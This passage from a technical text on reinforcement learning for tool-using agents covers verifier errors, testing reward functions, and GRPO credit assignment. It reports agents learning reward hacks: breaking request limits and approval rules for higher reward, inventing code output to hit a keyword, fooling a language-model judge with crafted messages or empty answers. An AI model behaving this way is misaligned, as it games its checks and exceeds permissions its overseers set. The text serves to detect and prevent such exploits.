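In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) studies what an agent learns when breaking a rule earns a higher reward than obeying it. In each task, the agent can finish the job within the rules, but at least one forbidden route earns more than the best permitted one. In one set of tasks, for example, the agent completes computing jobs partly by sending requests to an outside service. The instructions limit how many requests it may send, but requests beyond the limit still work and produce more real output.

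Unlike the weak verifiers discussed earlier, this reward measures useful work correctly, but it does not account for whether the agent had permission to do the work in that way. Shen trained a four-billion-parameter model with GRPO under two rewards, one for the work alone and one that subtracts a penalty for any violation. The table shows 48 attempts per model on tasks with a restricted allowance.

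| Model | Broke a rule (%) | Finished within the rules (%) | Average work done (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.1 | 72.9 | 0.68 |
| Rewarded for work only | 75.0 | 25.0 | 0.91 |
| Rewarded for work, with penalty | 8.3 | 91.7 | 0.69 |

The second model did the most work because it sent requests it had no permission to send, so work done alone is a misleading measure of which model was best. When the instructions allowed more requests, the model trained with the penalty used them, and its average work rose to 0.97, compared with 0.83 for the untrained model. The penalty therefore didn't simply train the model to send fewer requests.

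The penalty has the form

$$R(\tau) = R_{\text{task}}(\tau) - \lambda I(\tau),$$

where $I(\tau)$ is 1 if the trajectory broke a rule at any point and 0 otherwise. It leaves the rewards of all compliant trajectories unchanged, so if the task reward is path-invariant, the new reward still treats every permitted path to the same result alike. To make the best permitted route more attractive than the best forbidden one, $\lambda$ must be larger than the difference between their rewards. If the forbidden route earns 1.0 and the permitted one 0.7, a penalty of 0.2 still leaves the violation ahead, at 0.8, while a penalty of 0.4 puts it behind. Shen used a penalty of 1. Because the penalty is the same for one violation as for ten, an agent that has already broken a rule has no further reason to hold back in that attempt.

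Removing conflicts from most of the training tasks only delays the problem. After the same length of training, the model took a profitable violation in 18.8 per cent of restricted attempts when a quarter of the training tasks offered one, and in 81.3 per cent when all of them did. But after 128 updates, the model trained with violations available in a quarter of tasks took one in 97.9 per cent of attempts.

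The penalty also worked less well on a model that had already learned to break the rules. It reduced profitable violations compared with further training on work alone, but did not eliminate them. This may be partly because GRPO compares attempts within a group, so the penalty cancels out if every attempt breaks a rule. At a violation rate of 97.9 per cent, about 84 per cent of groups of eight would contain only violations if the attempts were independent. The penalty is therefore more useful from the start of training, while the model still produces compliant attempts for comparison.

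The model's training did carry over to other kinds of rules. In 32 new tasks, the agent had to publish a finished product after the requirements for evidence or approval had changed during the task. Both trained models did all the required work, so checking the work alone could not have distinguished them. The model trained on work alone also followed the rules in 53.1 per cent of attempts, compared with 89.1 per cent for the model trained with the penalty.

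These experiments used one small model and simulated tasks in which a program can detect every violation. In ordinary work, many requirements are unwritten or need judgement, and a penalty can only apply to violations that the verifier detects.

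## Testing a reward function before training on it

A verifier can reject valid work (a *false negative*) or accept invalid work (a *false positive*). Designers can look for both mistakes before training by giving the verifier work whose correct score they already know.

Suppose the verifier for the flight question searches the answer for the text "17 degrees". An agent that looks everything up and reports "17 °C" gets 0. If one other attempt in its group of four wrote "17 degrees" and the remaining two failed, the accepted answer gets an advantage of +1.73, while the rejected one gets −0.58, the same as the real failures. The agent learns the wording the verifier accepts, which wastes some training but does little harm. If "17 °C" was the only correct answer in the group, all four attempts score 0 and the agent learns nothing from them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards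 under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical example, in which a checker may mark 12/36 wrong because the answer key has 1/3.

A false positive is usually worse, because training then reinforces invalid work, such as the shortcuts described earlier.

Checkers that compare answers by fixed rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested three of them on answers to varied questions. At least 98 per cent of the answers they accepted were correct, but they recognised only 35 to 58 per cent of the correct answers. Language models used as judges tend to err by accepting wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, includes a comparison on mathematics problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4 per cent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected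 16.2 per cent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong ones.

### Random errors mostly slow learning

Let $r$ be the score an attempt deserves, 0 or 1, and $\tilde r$ the score the verifier gives. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of invalid attempts it accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of valid attempts it rejects. If the errors are otherwise random, the average score is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r] = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r.$$

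With $\rho^+ = 0.1$ and $\rho^- = 0.2$, invalid work earns 0.1 on average and valid work earns 0.8. The gap between them, $J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$, is 0.7, compared with 1 for a reward without errors. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so it learns from this gap. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that noise mainly slows learning as long as $J$ is above zero. At zero the reward carries no information, and below zero it favours invalid work. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial reward errors reproduced the boundary at zero.

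Models can tolerate many random errors in the reward. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the trainers reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions, so $J$ was 0.2. A seven-billion-parameter model still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9 per cent with correct rewards. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when they reversed only 30 per cent ($J$ = 0.4). More computation may not make up the loss. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that, for two small models trained with artificial errors, the accuracy gap persisted even with many more attempts per question.

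$J$ also gives false positives and false negatives equal weight, although they don't harm training equally. In coding experiments with $J = 0.3$, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

If a designer knows both error rates, solving the equation above for $r$ gives a corrected reward:

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r-\rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}.$$

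In the example, an accepted attempt counts as 1.29 and a rejected one as −0.14, so valid work averages 1 and invalid work averages 0. Cai and colleagues base their "backward" correction on this idea. GRPO's normalisation would cancel the correction, as it cancels potential-based shaping, so trainers have to apply it after normalisation. A second, "forward" correction needs only the false-negative rate, which trainers can estimate by sending about a tenth of the rejected answers to another verifier. Gupta and Joshi report that, with real verifiers, these corrections added 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward. Both corrections assume that the verifier's errors don't depend on how the agent answers.

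### Why systematic errors do more harm

If a verifier passes 10 per cent of wrong answers at random, no kind of wrong answer passes more often than another, so training has no shortcut to reinforce. A *systematic* error depends on a feature of the attempt, such as a word or a format. The agent can learn to produce that feature, which raises the verifier's error rate during training.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested the difference by planting errors in an otherwise exact verifier. They trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With the exact verifier, accuracy rose from about 20 to 90 per cent.

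| Planted error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random errors, in 20 or 50 per cent of cases | Slower, with similar final accuracy in most cases |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower, with similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in English | Much slower |
| Accepts numbers close to the right one | Stops improving early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stops improving early |
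| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy collapses to almost zero |

The models could learn to avoid the false negatives. When the verifier rejected English, one model switched to Chinese, and the other added repetitive text that confused the language detector. But if a verifier rejects everything in some category, such as every flight in December, the agent can't learn from those tasks.

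The two keywords had different effects because of the behaviour that came with them. With "Certainly", the model opened with that word and then mostly did the sum correctly. With "python", it wrote code that it had no means of running, invented an output and gave that as its answer. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t} A^*(y),$$

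where $S_t$ is the set of attempts that contain the trigger and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that attempt $y$ would get from a correct verifier.

If the verifier in the first GRPO example accepted any answer that names Lisbon, attempts 1 and 3 of the four would pass, because both asked about Lisbon. Their true advantages are +1.73 and −0.58, so $C = +0.58$, which means that naming Lisbon tends to go with good work. The agent would probably learn to find the destination and then stop improving, because the reward doesn't depend on getting the date right. If the verifier instead accepted any answer that names Paris, only the guess in attempt 4 would pass, so $C = -0.58$ and training would favour guessing over looking up the flight.

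Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many short phrases as triggers. Phrases that were common at the start led to collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau if it was positive. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage usually disappeared during training and did no damage.

When the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer errors at the start than when it accepted them on both sides, but training went worse. A one-sided error pushes the model towards answers that are always too high or always too low. These were planted errors in short sums without tools, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to agents. Still, the result shows that a test needs to identify which inputs a verifier gets wrong as well as how often it is wrong.

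### Metamorphic tests

Metamorphic testing can check a verifier without a perfect one to compare it with, which often doesn't exist. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then checks whether the program behaves as expected. For example, adding a full stop to a correct answer shouldn't make the verifier reject it. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026), which uses the method to test trained agents, points out that passing such tests is necessary but not sufficient for correctness. A verifier that accepts every answer would pass the full-stop test.

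*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) applied the method to four checkers of mathematical answers in a September 2026 audit. Xin took 4,990 correct answers, 2,000 of them synthetic, and applied 43 transformations, which produced 307,420 verdicts. Some transformations kept the meaning, such as rewriting a fraction as a decimal, so any rejection was certain to be a false negative. Accepting an answer whose meaning had been changed, for example by adding one to a number, was certain to be a false positive.

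| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted (%) | Verdict returned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2 | 100.0 |
| Three-stage checker (text, then number, then algebra) | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| Math-Verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9 | 100.0 |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8 | 100.0 |

Xin scored each checker only on the answer forms it is supposed to handle, so the checkers were tested on somewhat different sets of answers. On one shared set of pairs, the two settings of Math-Verify still gave different verdicts 49.9 per cent of the time. The three-stage checker judged every equivalent answer correctly when it returned a verdict, but on 12.7 per cent it crashed, timed out or couldn't read the input. If a training program scores a crash as 0, the agent gets the same reward as it would for a wrong answer.

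Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0 per cent of the failures of the default LaTeX setting and 74.1 per cent of those of the plain-expression setting. Both settings accepted one half written as a fraction but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. The 93.0 per cent partly reflects the choice of tests, because about half of the variants changed only whitespace or punctuation. But the LaTeX setting also rejected 37.2 per cent of those variants, compared with about 3 per cent of the rest. This weakness is easy to fix by removing such characters before the comparison.

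The most instructive false positives came from the three-stage checker, which allows an error of one part in 10,000. It rejected every off-by-one answer when the correct number was below 10,000 and accepted every one from 10,000 upward, where the tolerance reaches a whole unit. The average false-positive rate of 16.0 per cent on these tests does not show this split. Such a tolerance may be harmless for a measurement, but with booking numbers it would let the checker accept a different traveller's flight.

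Xin tested single answers, not tool trajectories, and did not train any models. Real models also won't produce each of these variants equally often, so the acceptance rates don't predict how often a checker would fail in training.

### A proposed test suite for paths

The same method could test rewards on whole trajectories, though the suite proposed here has no published results. A person first confirms that a trajectory is correct. A program then changes it and runs the changed calls in a fresh copy of the environment, so that the tool results match the calls. Four changes should leave the score unchanged, and four should lower it.

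Take the longer version of the flight question, which asks for the weather and the exchange rate at the destination.

| Change | In the flight task | Correct effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder independent calls | Ask for the exchange rate before the weather | None |
| Swap equivalent tools | Get the same forecast from a second weather service | None |
| Add a harmless read | Also look up the departure gate | None |
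| Rename a tool and its schema | Call the weather tool `fetch_forecast` everywhere | None |
| Drop a needed call | Leave out the exchange rate, in the calls and in the answer | Lower |
| Corrupt an argument | Ask for the weather in London and report that | Lower |
| Give a right answer without evidence | Skip the flight lookup and guess Lisbon | Lower |
| Leave an unwanted side effect | Answer correctly, but also cancel the flight | Lower |

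We can try this kind of test on four rewards from the earlier sections. The answer check compares the final answer with the correct one, and the state check compares the booking database with the correct final database. The matching reward is Qian and colleagues' reward applied to the finished list of calls. A cross marks a wrong result.

| Trajectory | Answer check (0–1) | State check (0–1) | Matching (−3 to 4) | TIER (0–10) |
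|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Reordered calls | 1 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Second weather service | 1 | 1 | below 4 ✗ | 10 |
| Extra read | 1 | 1 | 3.83 ✗ | 10 |
| Renamed tool | 1 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| No exchange rate | 0 | 1 ✗ | 1.78 | 5 |
| Weather in London | 0 | 1 ✗ | 3.33 | 5 |
| Lucky guess | 1 ✗ | 1 ✗ | 2.44 | 10 ✗ |
| Cancelled flight | 1 ✗ | 0 | 3.83 | 10 ✗ |

None of the four rewards passes every test. The matching reward lowers the score for all four bad changes, but it deducts 0.17 points both for cancelling the traveller's flight and for looking up the gate. The suite should therefore also require every good variant to score higher than every bad one. Multiplying the answer check by the state check, as *τ-bench* does, leaves only the lucky guess undetected.

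A designer could catch the guess by requiring the city in the weather query to appear in an earlier tool result. That rule also needs testing, because if the flight record gives the airport code LIS instead of the city's name, a simple text comparison would reject an agent that hadn't guessed.

Designers also have to decide which changes are harmless. A second weather service is equivalent only if it returns the same forecast and costs no more. Reordering steps can break a rule, for example if an identity check is moved after the booking lookup when company policy requires the check first. Writing these decisions down before the tests prevents designers from excusing each failure afterwards. Designers of agents that work turn by turn would probably add a ninth change, a failed call followed by a successful retry, for which TIER deducts a point.

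### How many tests are enough

If a verifier gets a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases wrong, it passes all $n$ independent tests with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For $n = 300$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is about 0.05. So if 300 independent tests produce no failures, the error rate is below about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. For $n$ tests without a failure, the upper limit on the error rate at the same confidence is about $3/n$. To establish the 1 per cent limit for each of the eight changes separately, a designer needs 300 tests per change, or 2,400 in total.

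The tests must be independent, so 300 variants of one trajectory don't count as 300 tests. They must also cover the cases that matter. A designer who tested the three-stage checker only on numbers below 10,000 would miss its off-by-one error.

Even 1 per cent is a loose standard for training. Each of the longer runs by Egashira and colleagues scored up to 128,000 attempts, with 256 per step for up to 500 steps. A set of 300 tests would miss a flaw that affects one attempt in a thousand 74 per cent of the time, but the flaw would occur about 128 times in a full-length run. That may be enough for training to reinforce whatever triggers the flaw, if the agent can reproduce it.

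### The ARE verifier

*ARE* (2025), which describes the simulation platform behind the *Gaia2* benchmark, reports tests of this kind on a verifier for tool-using agents. The agent works in a simulated smartphone with 12 apps and 101 tools. For each task, people list the changes the agent must make, such as sending a message or moving an appointment. The verifier compares the agent's changes with this list and ignores actions that only read data.

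It first checks that the agent used each of these tools the right number of times. It then pairs each required action with one the agent took. It compares arguments such as email identifiers exactly and uses a language model to judge flexible ones such as the wording of a message. The agent can take independent actions in any order, but an action that depends on another must come after it. Some tasks also have time limits.

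On the proposed suite, this design would accept reordered calls and extra reads, and reject the cancelled flight. It would accept the lucky guess, because the flight lookup is a read. It would also reject some valid alternatives, since it assumes each task has only one correct set of changes. An agent fails if it sends a message through a different app from the one in the solution. It also fails if it puts an appointment in the wrong place and then corrects it, although a comparison of final states would accept this. *ARE* presents this strictness as an advantage where safety matters.

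During reinforcement learning experiments, the agent learned to write messages that made the language model accept work it should have rejected. The developers added another check that the agent's messages make sense overall.

*ARE* also describes unit tests for the verifier, which take correct action sequences and change them in ways that either preserve or destroy their validity. The verifier must accept the valid sequences and reject the invalid ones. These tests are fast enough to rerun after each change to the verifier. But the paper acknowledges that they catch only failures someone thought of, and that the altered sequences may not resemble what agents really do.

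The developers therefore also labelled 450 real trajectories by hand and compared the labels with the verdicts of two verifiers, the ARE verifier and a language model that received all the actions and criteria in a single prompt.

| Verifier | Agreement with people | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| ARE verifier | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Precision is the share of accepted trajectories that were valid, and recall is the share of valid trajectories that the verifier accepted. The figures imply that about 140 of the 450 trajectories were valid, and that the language model alone accepted roughly a third of the invalid ones, while the ARE verifier accepted one or two.

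That puts $J$ at about 0.5 for the language model and 0.95 for the ARE verifier. If the errors were random, even the language model's errors would only slow learning. The exploit found in training shows why it is unsafe to assume random errors when a language model reads text that the agent wrote.

### Does a leaky test suite damage the agent?

Finding a false positive doesn't show how much harm it would do. Chuyifei Zhang's comparison of weak and strong tests for Python programs is the most direct evidence on this, because it measured the false positives before training and the harm afterwards. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the question, the number of runs and the largest acceptable loss before seeing results.

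Before training, the model wrote 16 programs for each task. An audit then measured what share of the programs that passed a task's original tests failed the stronger tests. This share predicted which tasks would reward wrong programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the tasks the audit flagged, 45.9 per cent of the rewarded programs failed the stronger tests, compared with 2.1 per cent on the others. Repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 tasks would remove about half of the rewards for wrong programs.

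The leaks inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, while the loss on new tasks was only 0.20 points. With 95 per cent confidence, the true loss was below 0.75 points, half the preset limit of 1.5. The inflated reward was therefore a poor measure of what the model had learned.

Some of the conditions for training to do real damage were present. In about 12 per cent of groups with at least one passing program, every passing program failed the stronger tests, so all of the positive advantage went to suspect programs. But on the task with the largest persistent leak, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong were different, so there was no single trick for training to reinforce.

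These rewards also did not grow in further 800-step runs with two other models, although the test could easily have missed a four-point rise for one of them. The result supports fixing leaky tests to measure progress correctly, but it may not apply to larger models or to agents with tools.

### Exploits that appear only during training

Static tests use a fixed set of inputs, but training shifts the agent's outputs toward whatever raises the reward. Gupta and Joshi conclude that tests before training may understate how often an agent will find exploitable errors, though they note that nobody has measured this directly. In one study they cite, a verifier caught 68 per cent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 per cent from a stronger one.

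A judge can also fail on inputs that no tester would expect. In another experiment in the survey, five of ten training runs against a language-model judge collapsed, mostly because the model learned to submit empty answers, which the judge accepted. Retraining the judge on known exploits prevented these collapses, but a further search found new inputs that the retrained judges wrongly accepted 9 to 31 per cent of the time.

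Designers therefore need to keep testing while the agent trains. They can score a sample of its attempts with a second, stricter verifier whose scores don't affect the reward. If the reward and the stricter score rise together, training is probably working. If the reward rises while the stricter score stalls or falls, the agent has probably found an exploit. In the train puzzles that Helff and colleagues used, the two scores diverged only after about 250 training steps, so a comparison at the start would have missed the problem.

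The second verifier should fail in different ways from the first. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which the agent's exploits also fooled the stronger language model the researchers used to measure real quality. The second verifier also has to stay out of the reward, or the agent may learn to exploit it too.

If a correct but expensive verifier exists, trainers can use it on only some of the steps. Egashira and colleagues found that using it on every tenth step was enough to prevent most of the plateaus, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the models still produced the trigger, but learned to combine it with correct work.

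People should also read a sample of the trajectories with the highest rewards. If 5 per cent of these trajectories contain an exploit, a random sample of 60 will include at least one that does about 95 per cent of the time. Readers can find problems sooner by starting with cases where two verifiers disagree, or where an agent succeeded with unusually few tool calls. They still have to recognise the exploit, which is difficult when an agent makes normal-looking searches and ignores the results.

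Reading outputs also reveals errors in the stricter verifier. Chuyifei Zhang examined the rewarded programs that had failed the stronger tests, and the first set of rules classed 69 per cent of them as wrong. That share fell to 60 per cent and finally to 48 as further review found more cases in which the stronger tests were at fault, for example because they rejected correct code or used invalid inputs.

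## What happens when every step gets the same credit

Plain GRPO gives every token in a trajectory the same advantage, so in attempt 2 of the earlier group, training discourages the correct flight lookup as much as the query about London. It also reinforces mistakes in successful attempts. If attempt 1 had needlessly looked up the departure gate, that call would have received an advantage of +1.73.

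Uniform credit, which gives every step the same credit, becomes less informative to the agent as trajectories get longer. In Zhang's example, one wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it.

### Good calls in failed attempts

Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, measured how often failed attempts contain good calls. They trained a three-billion-parameter search agent to answer factual questions, and counted the first search of a failed attempt as correct if it returned the same documents as a successful attempt. The share of failed attempts with a correct first search rose during training to about 60 per cent by step 140, so the update was then discouraging a good search in most failed attempts.

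Successful attempts make the same searches, and their positive advantages help offset the negative credit those searches get in failed attempts. In the flight group, the advantages of the three attempts that made the lookup add up to 1.73 − 0.58 − 0.58 ≈ +0.58. The total is positive because the only attempt without the lookup failed. If every successful attempt makes a call once and no failed attempt makes it more than once, the total can't be negative, because the advantages of the whole group add up to zero. Uniform credit usually weakens the signal for such a good call without reversing it.

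### Groups without signal

GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all receive the same reward, and such groups are very common on hard tasks. If an agent solves a task 2 per cent of the time, a group of eight contains no success with probability $0.98^8 \approx 0.85$. Groups of 64 would reduce this to 27 per cent, but they need eight times as many attempts per task. Equal-reward groups are just as common on tasks that the agent solves 98 per cent of the time, because all the attempts in a group often succeed.

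At a 2 per cent success rate, 93 per cent of the groups with at least one success have exactly one. Every token in that successful trajectory gets an advantage of +2.65, including the tokens in any mistaken steps.

### When tool calls get negative credit overall

Advantages sum to zero across the attempts in a group, but not necessarily across their tool-call tokens, because failed attempts may contain more of those tokens. *When Credit Turns Against Tools*, a November 2026 study, works out when the sum over tool-call tokens becomes negative. It analyses multi-turn GRPO (MT-GRPO), a common variant that counts each attempt's reward once per turn when computing the mean and standard deviation.

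Take one correct and one incorrect attempt:

| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 2 | 4 |
| Tool-call tokens | 20 | 80 |
| Tool-call tokens per turn | 10 | 20 |
| Advantage | +1.41 | −0.71 |
| Tokens × advantage | +28.3 | −56.6 |

The rewards counted by turn are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 1/3 and a standard deviation of 0.471. This gives the two advantages, and the total over all tool-call tokens is about −28. In general, if a group contains both successes and failures and rewards are 0 or 1,

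$$\sum_i m_i A_i = M\sigma\,(\bar m^{+}-\bar m^{-}),$$

where $m_i$ is the number of tool-call tokens in attempt $i$, $M$ is the number of turns in the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. $\bar m^{+}$ and $\bar m^{-}$ are the average numbers of tool-call tokens per turn in correct and incorrect attempts. Here that is 6 × 0.471 × (10 − 20) ≈ −28. The total is negative exactly when incorrect attempts contain more tool-call tokens per turn, even if most attempts succeed.

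Counting by turn makes the effect smaller in this example. Ordinary GRPO counts each attempt once, so the advantages would be +1 and −1, and the total would be −60.

The study trained a three-billion-parameter model for 500 steps on mathematics problems, with Python as the tool. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 39.0 per cent at step 200, then fell to 26.6 per cent. A reference model without tools scored 35 per cent.

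| Average during training | Steps 1–200 | Steps 201–500 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that used a tool (%) | 67.8 | 72.1 |
| Calls that ran successfully (%) | 69.4 | 48.4 |
| Calls per correct attempt | 1.13 | 1.16 |
| Calls per incorrect attempt | 1.13 | 2.03 |
| Tool-call tokens per turn, correct minus incorrect | −24 | −122 |

Total tool credit was negative in 80.8 per cent of batches, yet the agent used tools slightly more often, and its calls got worse. The negative credit may have made the calls worse, but bad calls also lead to longer failed attempts, which produce negative credit. The measurements are consistent with each problem reinforcing the other, but they don't show which came first.

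### Length weighting and retries

The total also depends on how the training program averages over tokens. Suppose the correct attempt above has 200 tokens and the incorrect one has 800, so tool calls make up a tenth of each. If both attempts have equal weight, the average tool credit is (0.1 × 1.41 − 0.1 × 0.71)/2 ≈ +0.035. If every token has equal weight, as in MT-GRPO, the incorrect attempt counts four times as much and the average becomes −28.3/1,000 ≈ −0.028.

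Switching from equal weight per attempt to equal weight per token raised the share of the 500 training batches with negative tool credit from 8.2 to 80.8 per cent. Credit changed from positive to negative in 73.6 per cent of the batches and from negative to positive in 1.0 per cent.

Retries lengthen the failed attempts. When its first tool call failed to run, the model called a tool again on the next turn 89.4 per cent of the time, compared with 11.9 per cent when the first call ran. The median attempt then continued for 2,048 tokens after a failure and 107 after a success. Most of the study's other experiments limit each turn to 2,048 tokens, so the limit may have cut many of these continuations short. Retries were also more common in incorrect attempts than in correct ones for all four models tested on mathematics. For the three-billion-parameter model, the rates were 60.6 and 36.0 per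 cent. If the agent repairs its code and still gives a wrong answer, the repair gets the same negative advantage as the original error.

### TACA's three corrections

The study's remedy, Transition-Aware Credit Assignment (TACA), keeps the outcome reward and makes three changes to training.

*Advantage Projection* computes the average advantage over all tool-call tokens in a group. If the average is negative, it adds the absolute value of that average to each of those tokens' advantages. In the example the average is −28.3/100 ≈ −0.28, so the advantages on tool calls rise from +1.41 and −0.71 to about +1.70 and −0.42, and their total becomes zero. Tokens outside the calls keep their original advantages.

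*Decision Contrast* compares attempts that used a tool with attempts that answered directly:

$$U = \frac{n}{n+\eta}\,(\bar R_{\text{tool}}-\bar R_{\text{direct}}).$$

$\bar R_{\text{tool}}$ and $\bar R_{\text{direct}}$ are the average rewards of the two sets, $n$ is the size of the smaller set, and $\eta$ shrinks $U$ when that set is small. Suppose three of five attempts with a tool succeed, and one of three attempts without a tool succeeds. With $\eta = 1$, $U$ is 0.75 × (0.60 − 0.33) = 0.2. Training adds a multiple of $U$ to the advantage of the tokens that open a tool call and subtracts it from the advantage of the tokens that open a direct answer.

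*Supervised Replay* stores tool calls from successful attempts and trains the model to reproduce them in their original context.

| Model and task | MT-GRPO (%) | TACA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, six mathematics benchmarks | 28.6 | 33.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, same benchmarks | 39.9 | 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, same benchmarks | 42.6 | 46.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, same benchmarks | 13.6 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, programming (unit-test score) | 42.0 | 53.7 |
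| Qwen2.5-1.5B, WebShop (success rate) | 56.8 | 67.2 |

The programming score is an unweighted average over four sources of problems. The score on one source rose from 25 to 50, while scores on the other three rose by between 4.9 and 10.9 points.

With the smallest Qwen model, removing Advantage Projection lowered mathematics accuracy from 33.2 to 30.3 per cent, removing Decision Contrast lowered it to 30.6, and removing Supervised Replay lowered it to 30.2. Replay is a form of imitation, so the version without it tests the two credit corrections on their own. Together, the two corrections gained 1.6 points over MT-GRPO, about a third of the full method's improvement. The study used one training seed, so a difference of this size could be partly chance. It also did not test replay alone.

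Advantage Projection removes a penalty, but it also works partly as a bonus for calling tools. Inside a call, it adds the same amount to every possible next token, which has almost no effect on average. The addition does have an effect at the token that opens a call, because a direct answer doesn't receive it. This bonus applies whenever failed attempts contain more tool-call tokens per turn, even on problems where tools don't help. Decision Contrast can offset the bonus, but only in groups that contain both kinds of attempt.

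### The echo trap and template collapse

*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had already reported collapse in multi-turn training. The researchers trained small models on simple games and on WebShop. Early in training, the models reasoned about each game in varied ways. Later they repeated the same phrases and choices, and performance collapsed, a pattern the researchers call the echo trap. The spread of rewards within groups often narrowed before performance collapsed. In one game, the spread fell sharply at step 40 and the average reward collapsed at step 90. After the size of the gradient suddenly jumped, training usually did not recover.

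Training only on the tasks with the most varied rewards delayed or prevented the collapse. With PPO on the game Frozen Lake, keeping 75 per cent of the data extended stable training from 100 to 140 steps, and keeping 50 per cent prevented collapse.

Uniform credit can't be the whole cause of the echo trap, because the trap also occurred in a one-turn game and with PPO, which gives different steps different advantages.

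A follow-up paper, *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), connects collapse to groups without signal. Trainers often add terms to the objective that keep the model close to its starting point or keep its outputs varied. These terms act on every attempt, whatever its reward. The researchers sorted tasks by how much their rewards varied. On tasks with less variation, the part of the gradient that came from rewards was smaller, but the part from the added terms was the same size. The added terms therefore dominated the update on tasks with nearly equal rewards.

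They argue that this produces template collapse, in which the agent's reasoning still varies between attempts but no longer depends on the task. Entropy, the usual measure of variety, doesn't detect this, so they instead measured how well a piece of reasoning identifies the task that produced it. One version of this measure correlated at 0.39 with final performance, while the correlations for entropy were slightly negative. The explanation requires the added terms, and TACA's main mathematics experiments used neither, so it can't account for MT-GRPO's weaker results there.

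### Falling probability and broken formats

Deng and colleagues found that the probability of correct responses began to fall while rewards were still rising. The decline accelerated after about step 120, the gradient exploded, and training collapsed. They argue that the model processes failed and successful attempts similarly, so lowering the probability of a failed attempt also lowers that of similar correct ones, especially when the failed attempt was already improbable. The lower probabilities then make the next update more damaging.

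Their remedy adds a penalty when an update makes an action less probable, but only in attempts that scored at least the group average. Every step still gets the same advantage. For two versions of a seven-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on seven question-answering datasets rose from 35.0 to 48.0 per cent and from 39.6 to 48.3 per cent. The starting figures were measured at the best point before training collapsed. The strongest method with intermediate rewards in their comparison reached 43.9 per cent, so in this setting, stabilising training with uniform credit raised accuracy more than adding intermediate rewards did.

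In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) locate the failure in the markers that structure a tool call. They trained two small models on 300 multi-turn BFCL tasks. With plain GRPO, Qwen2.5-1.5B's score fell from 3.5 per cent to zero and Qwen3-1.7B's from 12.5 to 1.5 per cent. At first the markers appeared in the wrong places. Eventually one model's outputs were mostly a marker that opens a call followed immediately by the marker that ends the turn.

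They then tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on ACEBench, another tool-use benchmark, in two formats.

| Training | ACEBench's own format (%) | Format used in training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 31.6 |
| GRPO | 24.8 | 0.0 |
| GRPO alternating with solutions to failed tasks | 8.8 | 21.6 |
| The same, with written analyses of attempts | 12.0 | 25.8 |

The collapsed model worked almost as well as before in a format it had not trained on. This supports the view that training had broken the model's use of the trained format but left its underlying ability intact. However, every version scored zero on multi-turn tasks in the untrained format, so the surviving ability was for single steps.

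Alternating reinforcement learning with imitation prevented the collapse. With solutions to failed tasks, it raised Qwen2.5-1.5B to 20.0 per cent on BFCL and Qwen3-1.7B to 23.3 per cent. With the written analyses as well, the two models reached 25.8 and 19.5 per cent respectively. The solutions cover tasks on which every attempt failed, where GRPO has no signal. At a success rate of 3.5 per cent, about three quarters of groups of eight attempts would contain no success. The alternating training also made performance in an unfamiliar format much worse, as the table shows.

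Imitation before reinforcement learning was less reliable. It brought Qwen2.5-1.5B to 17.3 per cent, but Qwen3-1.7B still collapsed to zero. Hao and colleagues attribute the collapse to a mismatch between the imitation examples and the later prompts, which contained an empty reasoning section that the examples lacked.

### Which explanations can hold together

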